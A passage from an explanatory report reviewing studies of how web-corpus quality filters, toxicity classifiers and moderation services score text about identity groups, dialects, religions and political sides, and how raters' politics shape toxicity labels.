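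For most of the filters, the study considered two situations, one in which a developer keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of pages and one in which the developer removes only the lowest-scoring 10%. If a filter affected all groups equally, each group would keep 10% of its pages in the first situation and lose 10% in the second.

A classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 21% of pages from music sites and 25% from film sites. If many of the documents that Deas and colleagues labelled AAE were really about hip hop, such a classifier may have given them high scores because of their subject. Length could also matter, because the AAE documents were about a third shorter than the others, and Lucy and colleagues found that most quality filters give short pages lower scores, while the Wikipedia classifier hardly penalizes them.

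Several filters kept religious pages at high rates. When only the top-scoring 10% of pages remained, fastText, a widely used language detector, kept 32% of pages by people who called themselves Christian, 31% of those by Catholics, 29% of those by youth pastors and 28% of those by atheists. Two quality filters trained partly or wholly on pages linked from Reddit kept 31% and 32% of the atheists' pages. A filter that measures how predictable a page is to a model of Wikipedia's language also kept sites about God and church at some of the highest rates of any topic.

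These results are evidence against the idea that filtering in general removes religious content from web corpora. They don't show how a harm filter would treat a sermon on sexual morality, because the study tested no harm filters and sorted pages by how their authors described themselves, not by the views expressed on the pages.

The evidence on activists is thinner. The language detector langdetect kept 94% of pages by self-described feminists and 95% of pages by people who called themselves an "ally", only slightly more than the roughly 91% it kept overall.

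The study's published tables list only the roles with the highest and lowest rates, and none of these is an LGBTQ role. LGBTQ roles may have been near the middle or too rare to include. Lucy and colleagues also chose not to examine race or gender, because few "about" pages state them and guessing risks errors. They mention a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues, which found that a filter for pairs of images and text excluded data from LGBTQ+ people at higher rates. That filter was designed for models that process images, so the finding may not apply to text filters.

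Some of the self-descriptions still reveal gender. When a developer removes the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, the Wikipedia classifier deletes 20% of pages by people who call themselves "momma" and 19% of those by a "mama" or "mommy". In Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark, however, a Wikipedia-based quality filter removed fewer mentions of women than of men. The two studies used different versions of the filter, but their results are compatible, because a filter that scores encyclopedic prose highly can keep biographies of notable women while deleting mothers' blogs. This would raise the share of text about women while lowering the share written by them.

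The clearest penalty in *AboutMe* is geographic. The language detector CLD2 removed pages from East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from northern Europe. East Asian sites include many product catalogues, which score poorly everywhere, but all four language detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some of these pages mix English with another language, and on others the detectors misclassified names of places and products as non-English text.

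### Where the choice of filter matters

The choice of harm filter strongly affects how much text about transgender people gets flagged. According to rates published by Stranisci and colleagues, the C4 list flagged about 2.1 times as many sentences as Dolma's classifier among those that mention cisgender people, and 3.7 times as many among those that mention transgender people. The published rates leave out sentences that no filter flagged, but this does not affect the ratios, because both filters ran on the same sentences. Hatebase flagged a smaller share of the transgender mentions than of the cisgender ones, because its slurs mostly target other groups.

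The difference was even greater for places. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the sentences in this set that mention Central America, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. A rate so close to 100% suggests that many of the sentences came from a few similar sites, perhaps sexual ones, so it may not hold for text about the region in general.

For queer slang, the quality filter may matter more than the toxicity filter. Veloso and colleagues measured how well a language model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing each slang term, then compared the results with the scores Dolma's own filters gave those sentences. Toxicity scores had no significant relationship with the model's performance, but the model did worse on terms with low quality scores. The researchers suggest that quality filters had removed similar text from the training data. Unusual language could also explain both the low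 quality scores and the poor predictions, since it differs from the filter's examples of good writing and is harder for any model to predict. Training one model with the quality filter and one without it would distinguish between these explanations.

AAE fares badly under a wider range of filters, including the C4 list, Dolma's toxicity classifier and most of the quality filters. A developer who replaced the C4 list with Dolma's classifier would probably keep more text about transgender people but could not count on the same gain for AAE. Any AAE that the classifier kept would still have to pass the quality filter.

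## Testing classifiers with controlled sentences

To test whether a group's name affects a classifier's score, researchers write a sentence, change only the group named in it and compare the scores. Any difference must come from the name. Removal rates for real pages can't isolate this effect. If a filter removes a larger share of pages about gay people than of pages about Catholics, the cause could be the word "gay" or any of the many other differences between the pages.

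### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in removal

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives the mildly rude sentence "My gay neighbours are a damn nuisance" a score of 0.82, and gives the same sentence with "Catholic" in place of "gay" a score of 0.77. A filter that deletes sentences scoring above 0.8 would delete the first and keep the second. With a threshold of 0.5 it would delete both, and with a threshold of 0.9 it would keep both, so the gap in scores would not affect what is deleted.

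*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports toxicity scores for the same sentence with four different singers' names. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90, while the versions naming Katy Perry, Taylor Swift and Rihanna scored 0.80, 0.74 and 0.69. A filter that deletes text scoring above 0.8 would remove only the sentence about Timberlake.

In a whole corpus, the effect of a gap in scores depends on how many texts score close to the threshold. Suppose a filter removes texts that score above 0.8, and that of 1,000 texts mentioning Catholics, 10 score above 0.8 and another 20 score between 0.75 and 0.8. If the same texts were about gay people and every score rose by 0.05, the filter would remove 30 instead of 10. If only one text had scored between 0.75 and 0.8, the same rise would increase removals from 10 to 11.

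### Why the word "gay" scored high

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

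In the team's test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), or roughly 370 toxic comments against 270 harmless ones. A classifier that treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity would therefore have matched the raters' labels on most of these comments. The classifier needed more harmless examples to learn which surrounding words distinguished the toxic comments from the harmless ones.

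"Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice. "Feminist" and "atheist" were about equally common in both. The mechanism therefore raises the scores only of identity words that appear unusually often in toxic comments.

To measure the effect, the team put identity words into templates such as "I am a <identity> person, ask me anything" and "I hate all <identity>". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The team then compared the false positive rate for each word, FPR_t, with the rate for all words together, FPR, and added up the differences:

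Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

The sum would be zero if the classifier made false positives equally often for every word. It measures only unevenness, so a classifier that wrongly flagged half of the harmless sentences for every word would also score zero.

To reduce the bias, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, assuming that encyclopedia text is harmless. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were. The sum of differences fell by 29%, so most of the bias remained. Adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce it. The classifier's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones hardly changed.

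*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) describes a larger test set that Jigsaw released later. It has nearly 2 million real comments with human labels, including 450,000 marked with the identities they mention. Jigsaw also ran a public competition to reduce the bias, a step that Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider.

### Changing the dialect

The same design can test how a classifier treats dialect, by changing a sentence's wording while keeping its meaning. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave an African American English (AAE) equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%. This comparison is less controlled than changing a name, because the AAE version adds a word that many speakers of other dialects consider rude.

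The main error rates come from real tweets. Two classifiers, each trained on a different collection that other researchers had labelled, were tested on tweets sorted by dialect. The table shows how often each classifier gave a tweet a label that the raters had not given it.

| Training collection | Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | "Offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
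| About 100,000 tweets | "Abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifiers were also more likely to mistake harmful tweets for harmless ones when the tweets were in White-aligned English. Among tweets that raters had called abusive, hateful or spam, the classifier trained on the larger collection labeled 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets harmless, compared with 4.2% of the AAE tweets.

The often-quoted figure of 46.3% is a poor guide to error rates on ordinary text. The smaller collection started from a list of hate-speech terms, and raters called only 17% of its tweets neither offensive nor hateful. Some tweets without the "offensive" label were hate speech, so not every error in that row involves a harmless tweet. When Sap and colleagues ran the same classifier on tweets by people who had reported their own race, it labelled Black authors' tweets offensive about 1.5 times as often as white authors',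 a much smaller gap than the fivefold one in the table. Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.45 with AAE in the two labelled collections but only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. Even when the correlation is weak, there can be a large gap among the few highest-scoring tweets, which are the ones a filter removes.

Jigsaw's remedy for identity words is harder to apply to dialect. A developer can find harmless text about gay people on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia contains almost no AAE, and raters had already labelled much of the AAE in the training data offensive. Hartmann and colleagues still list AAE among the kinds of text that Perspective flags too often. They add that outsiders can't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments caused this, because Jigsaw didn't fully document them.

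The hate-speech labels that language models assign can also depend on who is speaking. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that this changed some models' labels. Larger models changed their labels less often.

### Wrong flags in five moderation systems

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) audited Perspective, moderation services from Google and OpenAI, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Using only texts that should pass moderation, they divided the false positive rate for texts about each group by the rate for all the texts. For systems that return scores rather than verdicts, they used median scores. A result of 2 means harmless text about a group is wrongly flagged twice as often as harmless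 text in general, or has twice the median score.

One of the seven datasets was Jigsaw's set of templates. OpenAI had trained its system on similar templates, and the system's ratios were at or near zero for seven of the nine groups, but 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. Perspective had a ratio of 3.6 for LGBT people and 0.37 for Christians, years after Jigsaw published its remedy. A filter using Perspective wouldn't necessarily delete the sentences. If the overall median score were 0.05, for instance, a ratio of 3.6 would mean a median of 0.18 for LGBT people, well below the thresholds that most developers use.

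On the whole set of online comments and similar short texts, Perspective's worst ratio was 1.58, again for LGBT people. Only Google's service did better, at 1.20, but on longer texts such as film summaries its worst ratio was 3.58, compared with 1.22 for Perspective. Proebsting and colleagues credit Perspective's good results to Jigsaw's long attention to the problem. Using both kinds of text, they also estimated the effect of mentioning each identity, accounting for length, source and the presence of slurs or slang. The table converts their estimates for three systems into odds ratios, where 2 means that mentioning the group doubles the odds of a wrong flag.

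| Harmless text about | Claude | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religions | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Christians | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| LGBT people | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Straight people | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-white people | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| White people | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Women | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Men | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Disabled people | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Text about minorities isn't always more likely to be wrongly flagged. All three systems were more likely to wrongly flag text about white people than text about non-white people, and mentioning disability made little difference. The clearest gap is for religion, and it is the opposite of what critics claim when they say harm filters single out Christians. However, most of these texts are real comments, so their content may differ in ways the estimates don't account for. For example, comments about Islam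 may more often be about war or terrorism.

For each system, the researchers also read 50 harmless texts from the comment datasets that it had flagged or given a high score. Politics came up in 42 of the texts for OpenAI, 35 for Claude, 26 for Llama Guard, 25 for Google and only 6 for Perspective. The researchers counted any mention of a political figure, system or ideology. They didn't report how many of the correctly passed comments were political, so the flags may partly reflect what people argue about online. They also didn't sort the texts by political side.

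### The same attack on 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems, including Perspective and moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, on more than 1.3 million sentences they had constructed. Most of the sentences were hateful. Each of these began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added an insult, and most also encouraged hostility or violence. Every group appeared in 7,668 of the hateful sentences, with the same insults.

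The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.82 for attacks on groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.74 for religion. It was 0.58 for class, 0.56 for ideology and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Slurs may explain part of this gap, because the test sentences used them alongside neutral names for some groups. But the ranking also matches common definitions of hate speech, which cover race and religion but not political opinion. A filter that follows such a definition would remove more attacks on gay people than identical attacks on socialists or conservatives.

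Average scores for hateful sentences about two groups that matter in American politics depend heavily on the system. A high score means that the system detected the attack.

| System | Attacks on "Christians" | Attacks on "woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 |
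| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 |

In all six systems, attacks on Christians scored higher than the same attacks on "woke people". This is evidence against the view that such systems penalize hostility to progressives more than hostility to Christians. However, "woke people" is a poor stand-in for the left, since people mostly use the phrase as an insult. David Rozado has compared political groups more directly.

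OpenAI's service seems to flag text that scores above about 0.40, and the average score for attacks on "woke people" is very near that cutoff. A slightly higher cutoff could let many of these attacks through while still catching most attacks on Christians. Perspective's average scores for both groups are above a threshold of 0.5 and below one of 0.8.

### Slurs in friendly sentences

Fasching and Lelkes also wrote friendly sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". The average score across the seven systems was 0.62 with the most severe anti-Black slur, 0.53 with antisemitic slurs, 0.52 with homophobic slurs and below 0.04 with "commies". Claude scored the sentences with anti-Black slurs between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14.

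A filter based on Claude's scores would therefore probably delete friendly uses of these words, including those by members of the group, along with abusive ones. A filter based on OpenAI's scores would keep most of the friendly sentences. It is unclear which is correct, because a white stranger who writes such a sentence may well be mocking the people it praises.

Praise for extremists raises a similar problem. Mistral's service scored friendly sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while Perspective scored them 0.26 and OpenAI's service 0.02. The high score is a false positive only if praising white nationalists isn't hateful. On friendly sentences about ordinary groups named without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1.

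The study doesn't establish which scores are right, since it has no human ratings to compare them with. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now making that comparison. Newer models have since replaced the chatbots they tested.

### Newer models

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song tested four recent models from Chinese companies on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences. They used 421 sentence patterns, each filled in with the same seven groups. Before they restricted the comparison to identical sentences, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, appeared strongly biased. It wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group.

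On identical sentences, the model's error rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Most of its mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. For nearly all the other models and groups, the gap in wrong flags was close to zero. But only 96 of the patterns were harmless, too few to rule out small gaps.

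Some smaller models still flag harmless mentions of identity. In one example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a person wrote that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged the sentence, but Gemma-2-9B did not.

Missed abuse was a more consistent problem in Wang and Song's test. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, the models often described hatred of women as personal dislike. If used as a corpus filter, Hy4 would leave in a larger share of the abuse of women than of the abuse of other groups.

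Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists national origin as a protected characteristic but not immigration status. Hy4's excess rate of missed attacks on immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations cited the absence of immigrants from the list. Even before this change, Hy4 had classed the claim that more immigrants in government "will ruin our country" as legitimate political comment, although HateCheck labels it hateful. A developer who leaves a group off the list can therefore change how much hostility to that group stays in the corpus.

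### From test sentences to web pages

The group's name makes up a large part of an eight-word test sentence. On the clinic's page about HIV tests, "gay" might be one word in a hundred, so it would probably affect the score less, unless the developer scores each sentence separately. Real text also varies in ways that the controlled sentences do not. Among the web sentences that Stranisci and colleagues collected, Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. That gap may reflect the word "transgender" itself, other differences between the sentences, or both.

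None of the moderation services in these tests was built to filter a corpus. Jigsaw made Perspective for online comments, but some developers have also used it on training data. Hartmann and colleagues found this use in only 29 of the 223 papers that used Perspective. The results for Perspective and for classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments are therefore the most relevant to web corpora. The results for Claude or OpenAI's service would matter if a developer filtered a corpus with either of them or with a smaller classifier trained on their labels.

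To estimate how many harmless documents about a group a filter deletes, a researcher must multiply the number of such documents by the false positive rate at the developer's threshold. Controlled sentences don't provide the number of documents, and the false positive rate varies widely with the kind of text. In Proebsting and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless texts in the comment datasets but about 3% in the datasets of longer texts such as film summaries. At those rates, a filter would delete 200,000 or 30,000 of a million harmless documents about a group.

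## How the politics of labellers enter toxicity scores

A toxicity classifier predicts how its raters would have rated a text. If liberals and conservatives take offence at different things, the classifier's scores will depend partly on how many of each the developer hired.

### From ten votes to one label

Suppose ten Americans rate two comments. Comment A contains no rude words and says that "diversity" just means fewer white people. Comment B is a friendly joke containing the word "fuck". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every Democrat finds only A toxic, and every Republican and independent finds only B toxic.

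| Panel | Votes against A | Majority label for A | Votes against B | Majority label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Democrats, 2 Republicans, 1 independent | 7 | Toxic | 3 | Not toxic |
| 4 Democrats, 3 Republicans, 3 independents | 4 | Not toxic | 6 | Toxic |

The first panel is realistic. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues recruited raters from an online job marketplace without regard to party and got 66% Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. The second panel is close to the balanced group they recruited afterwards. A developer could also get the second row from the first panel's ten votes by counting each Democrat as four-sevenths of a vote and everyone else as two.

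Jigsaw averages its raters' votes, so comment A would get a label of 0.7 from the first panel and 0.4 from the second. If a classifier learned these labels exactly, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would delete A only under the first panel's label, and a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would keep it under both. A majority vote turns seven votes out of ten into "toxic", the same label as a unanimous vote. A classifier trained on such labels may score A close to 1, and then even a filter with a high threshold would delete text that people disagree about.

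Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, point out that even when every rater's vote is kept separate, a classifier makes the fewest errors by predicting the most common opinion. Their alternative predicts how each rater would vote, then lets the developer choose a jury of raters whose votes count. When they asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, the moderators picked 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset would have supplied. This and other changes in the juries reversed the verdict on 14% of comments. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of jurors' party affiliation.

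Raters often disagree in this way. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that raters disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech. In a separate test set, raters were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the disputed posts. A filter that deletes both categories would remove all of those posts, but a filter that deletes only hate speech would remove only the ones where "hate speech" won the vote.

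### What liberal and conservative raters find offensive

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined the raters. In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearing. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white liberals, two white conservatives and two Black people rated each post.

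Participants also answered questions about seven attitudes: support for free speech even when it offends, belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs, traditionalism, attachment to correct English, empathy and altruism. The table shows how conservative politics related to ratings of offensiveness. The first study's figures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and the second study's are regression coefficients, so their sizes can't be compared.

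| Kind of post | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Conservatives less offended (−0.37) | No significant link |
| AAE | No significant link | Conservatives more offended (0.14) |
| Swearing without slurs | Conservatives more offended (0.17) | Same direction, borderline (0.13) |

The result for anti-Black posts appeared only in the first study and the result for AAE posts only in the second, though people often cite them together. The second study's AAE posts could also contain swearing and slurs, which the first study excluded, so conservatives may have been reacting partly to those words. The second study also had far fewer raters, so the lack of a result for anti-Black posts there is weak evidence of no effect.

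Politics explains about 14% of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts in the first study (0.37²) and about 3% for swearing. The strongest predictor of ratings of the anti-Black posts was the scale of racist beliefs (correlation −0.51). Some statements on that scale are also political opinions, such as the claim that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. Scores on the scale also had a correlation of 0.70 with conservatism, so the study can't cleanly separate racial prejudice from conservative politics.

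In both studies, Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Hiring more Black raters might therefore do little by itself to stop classifiers from flagging the dialect. In the second study, conservatives also rated AAE posts as more racist, especially posts containing a reclaimed slur. Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters treat any mention of race as racist.

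### Republicans, Democrats and independents

Weerasooriya and colleagues collected ratings of 2,310 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six from each political group. The researchers also ran nine classifiers, including Detoxify, trained on well-known datasets, and took the majority verdict. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

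| Who is compared | General comments | Comments on abortion | Comments on guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Classifiers and Republicans | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Classifiers and Democrats | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

For comments about guns, what one group found offensive was essentially no help in predicting what another would find offensive. Labels for these comments depend so heavily on who gave them that no classifier could match all three groups.

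Republicans marked 94% of the general comments containing "fuck" as offensive, and Democrats marked 88%. The paper also gives two examples of comments without profanity that offended Democrats but not Republicans. One played down deaths from Covid, and the other resembled comment A above. The paper doesn't count how many such comments there were, so the examples show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

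Raters wanted to remove only a small part of what offended them. Of the general comments that their own group had marked as offensive, Democrats and Republicans each thought 23% should not be allowed on social media, and independents thought 17%. A developer who deletes everything raters mark as offensive will therefore delete far more than those raters would want removed. Of the three groups, Republicans wanted to remove the largest share of the comments about guns that offended them (26%), and Democrats the largest share of those about abortion (23%).

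Asking raters to predict the other side's reaction doesn't solve the problem either. Republicans and independents agreed fairly well (0.57) about which abortion comments would offend Democrats, but their predictions matched what Democrats found offensive no better than chance. A developer who saw only the agreement between raters would think the labels were reliable.

### Whether classifiers copy their raters' politics

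*Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how labellers' politics affect a model's ratings. One Republican, one Democrat and one independent rated each of 3,750 YouTube comments as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. The team trained one copy of a language model on each political group's labels and ran the copies on 150,000 new comments.

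The model trained on Democrats' labels and the one trained on independents' labels agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67, while the copy trained on Republicans' labels agreed with each of them at 0.57. Any two models trained on different people's labels will disagree somewhat, so the gap between these figures is a better guide to the effect of party than either figure alone. The Republican copy classed a new comment defending transgender soldiers against a proposed ban as negative, while the other two classed it as positive. These labels measure attitudes to a group, not toxicity, but a classifier would learn toxicity labels in the same way.

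The evidence that Perspective's scores have a partisan tilt is slight. Sap and colleagues compared its scores for their 571 posts with ratings from liberals and from conservatives. Seven of the eight comparisons showed no significant difference. In the eighth, the scores were slightly closer to liberals' ratings, but the result was borderline. Other attitudes mattered more. On posts in African American English, Perspective's scores matched racism ratings more closely when the raters valued tradition and correct English. The researchers call this comparison a pilot.

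### Norms of decency and norms against hate

These results could suggest that word lists and hate classifiers lean in opposite political directions. Word lists like C4's ban swearing and sexual terms whatever opinion a page expresses, which fits traditional norms of decency. Hate classifiers target text that demeans minorities, which fits norms that progressives tend to hold more strongly.

In the first of Sap and colleagues' studies, taking offence at swearing had a correlation of 0.25 with traditionalism and a lower one with conservatism. The people most offended by anti-Black posts were those who believed that hate speech harms its targets, a belief more common among liberals. Sap and colleagues also note that the makers of some hate-speech datasets chose raters for their liberal views, which would deliberately build liberal norms into the labels.

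The difference over swearing is small, though. Democrats were offended by 88% of the comments containing "fuck", so a filter that deletes them follows a norm that both parties largely share, at least for arguments under news videos. None of these studies had liberals and conservatives judge the pages that the C4 list deleted. Many of those pages contained sexual words but no swearing, and the two groups might disagree much more about them.

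Classifiers trained to detect offensive language also learn norms of decency. In the YouTube study, the labels from nine classifiers agreed slightly more with Republicans' labels than with Democrats' on general comments, but were slightly closer to Democrats' on abortion and guns. Weerasooriya and colleagues observe that automatic methods often rely on profanity, while human raters pay more attention to who is being attacked.

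Conservatives sometimes apply the label "hate speech" more often than other raters do. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports this pattern among Republicans and conservatives who rated social media posts about US elections, though the association was weak (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). One possible reason is that election posts attack parties and their voters, so conservatives were targeted more often than they would be in a collection of anti-Black posts.

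Labellers who try to protect a minority can also judge text more strictly than its members do. According to *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside the targeted group rated content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A filter based on the outsiders' ratings may delete text that the targeted groups would keep.

The division therefore describes kinds of text better than it describes kinds of filter. If developers run a word list and then a hate classifier, the effects of the two are unlikely to cancel out, because they remove different pages. The list deletes a rapper's lyrics for their swearing, and the classifier deletes a politely worded attack on immigrants.

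### When a language model does the rating

Language models now do much of the labelling that crowdworkers used to do. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a model's politics could affect its labels by having six models answer as invented people. These personas ranged from schoolteachers to political activists, according to the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026). Each model first took the Political Compass, an online test with an economic and a social axis, as each of 200,000 personas. The researchers kept the personas with extreme results and had the models adopt them while identifying hate speech.

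Adopting a persona hardly changed the models' overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B classified 80.8% of statements correctly without a persona and 81.3% with one. Personas did change the share of statements flagged, and all three text-only models flagged the most with personas on the libertarian left. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 36.7% of statements with those personas and 31.5% with personas on the authoritarian right. But Qwen2.5-32B flagged the fewest with personas on the authoritarian left, so left-wing economics alone didn't make a model stricter.

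Personas from the same quadrant of the political map usually agreed more with one another than with those from other quadrants. In Llama-3.1-70B, average agreement was 0.88 within a quadrant and 0.84 between quadrants. Authoritarian-left personas were again an exception, agreeing slightly more in that model with libertarian-right personas than with one another.

The differences were larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. All the posts were hateful, so a lower figure in this table means more missed abuse.

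| Model | Attacks on Democrats flagged by left / right personas | Attacks on Republicans flagged by left / right personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% / 42% | 51% / 41% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% / 44% | 45% / 51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65% / 49% | 56% / 68% |

In the two larger models, left and right personas each caught more of the attacks on their own side. In the smallest model, left personas flagged more attacks on everyone. Civelli and colleagues suspect that larger models are more partisan because they play their roles better, but three models from two families are too few to establish that.

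Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found a weaker effect when they varied the wording of prompts for eight other models. Personas moved the models' Political Compass results by several points on a 20-point scale, but the typical shift in the average probability of hate was at most 0.13. The researchers consider this shift modest, although it could still move many borderline texts across a threshold. Their average also combined attacks on ten identity groups, so it would hide a persona that was stricter about one group and more lenient about another.

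Developers have little reason to give a labelling model an extreme persona, so its behaviour without one matters more. Pofcher and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, with no persona and no extra training, matched 59.6% of Democrats' labels, 58.6% of independents' and 55.2% of Republicans'. Debevc and colleagues found much larger differences between target groups. Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B caught 96% of the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people and 60% of those about Christians. It also wrongly flagged more posts in the LGBTQ+ set. If half the posts in each set were hateful, its published precision implies that it flagged about two-thirds of the harmless posts in the LGBTQ+ set and about a quarter of those in the Christian set.

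## The complaint that harm filters suppress conservative speech

Conservative critics argue that AI companies define hate so broadly that it includes mainstream conservative views on sex, immigration and religion. They say the companies' classifiers flag insults against groups that the left sees as disadvantaged, but let through the same insults against men, conservatives or Republicans. They also say developers leave conservative news outlets out of training data, so models learn about politics from the other side's press.

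Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence: the rules and labelled examples behind a classifier, scores for matched sentences, or a count of an outlet's pages before and after filtering. The best-known critics have tested chatbots' answers and moderation services, which check what people post or what a chatbot writes, but they have not tested filters on web corpora.

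### The first complaint about Perspective

The complaint dates to the year Jigsaw launched Perspective API, when the far-right website Infowars claimed that the service generally scored conservative and libertarian comments as more toxic than "establishment talking points". Infowars' *Google Robo-Tool Flags Conservative Comments as "Toxic"* (2017) based this claim on a handful of comments about Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and abortion. The writer chose the examples, so they can't show what Perspective generally did. Comments on opposite sides of a debate also differ in wording, which could affect their scores.

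The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, files this article under an incident about high toxicity scores for text involving women and minorities. Both complaints can be true, since a classifier that reacts to particular words can penalise people on either side who use them. When Sap and colleagues later compared Perspective's scores with liberals' and conservatives' ratings, they found hardly any partisan bias.

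Infowars's early complaint was about the moderation of news comments, but some developers later used the same tool, Perspective, to filter web training data.

### What OpenAI counts as hate

Weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Brian Chau, a software engineer writing for UnHerd (2022), criticised the rules behind the company's moderation service. OpenAI had described these rules four months earlier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The service treats text as hateful if it threatens, insults or demeans "specific chosen groups" or their members because of their identity. Derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements also count, but neutral statements about a group and hateful remarks quoted for the purpose of comment do not.

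Chau objected that such rules can label factual statements as hateful. OpenAI had trained its classifier to treat sentences calling a demographic group selfish as hateful. In the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, Americans describe themselves as more self-interested than people elsewhere do. Chau expected the classifier to flag any report of such differences. Chau saw no sign that the OpenAI researchers were partisans and blamed discrimination law, which gives companies a ready-made list of protected groups.

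Under OpenAI's written definition, a report of survey results is a neutral statement and should pass. But a classifier learns from examples and may pick up a cruder rule than the definition. Markov and colleagues found that their models could rate the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. Such a classifier would give a higher hate score to any text that uses the phrase, including a calm argument for tighter borders.

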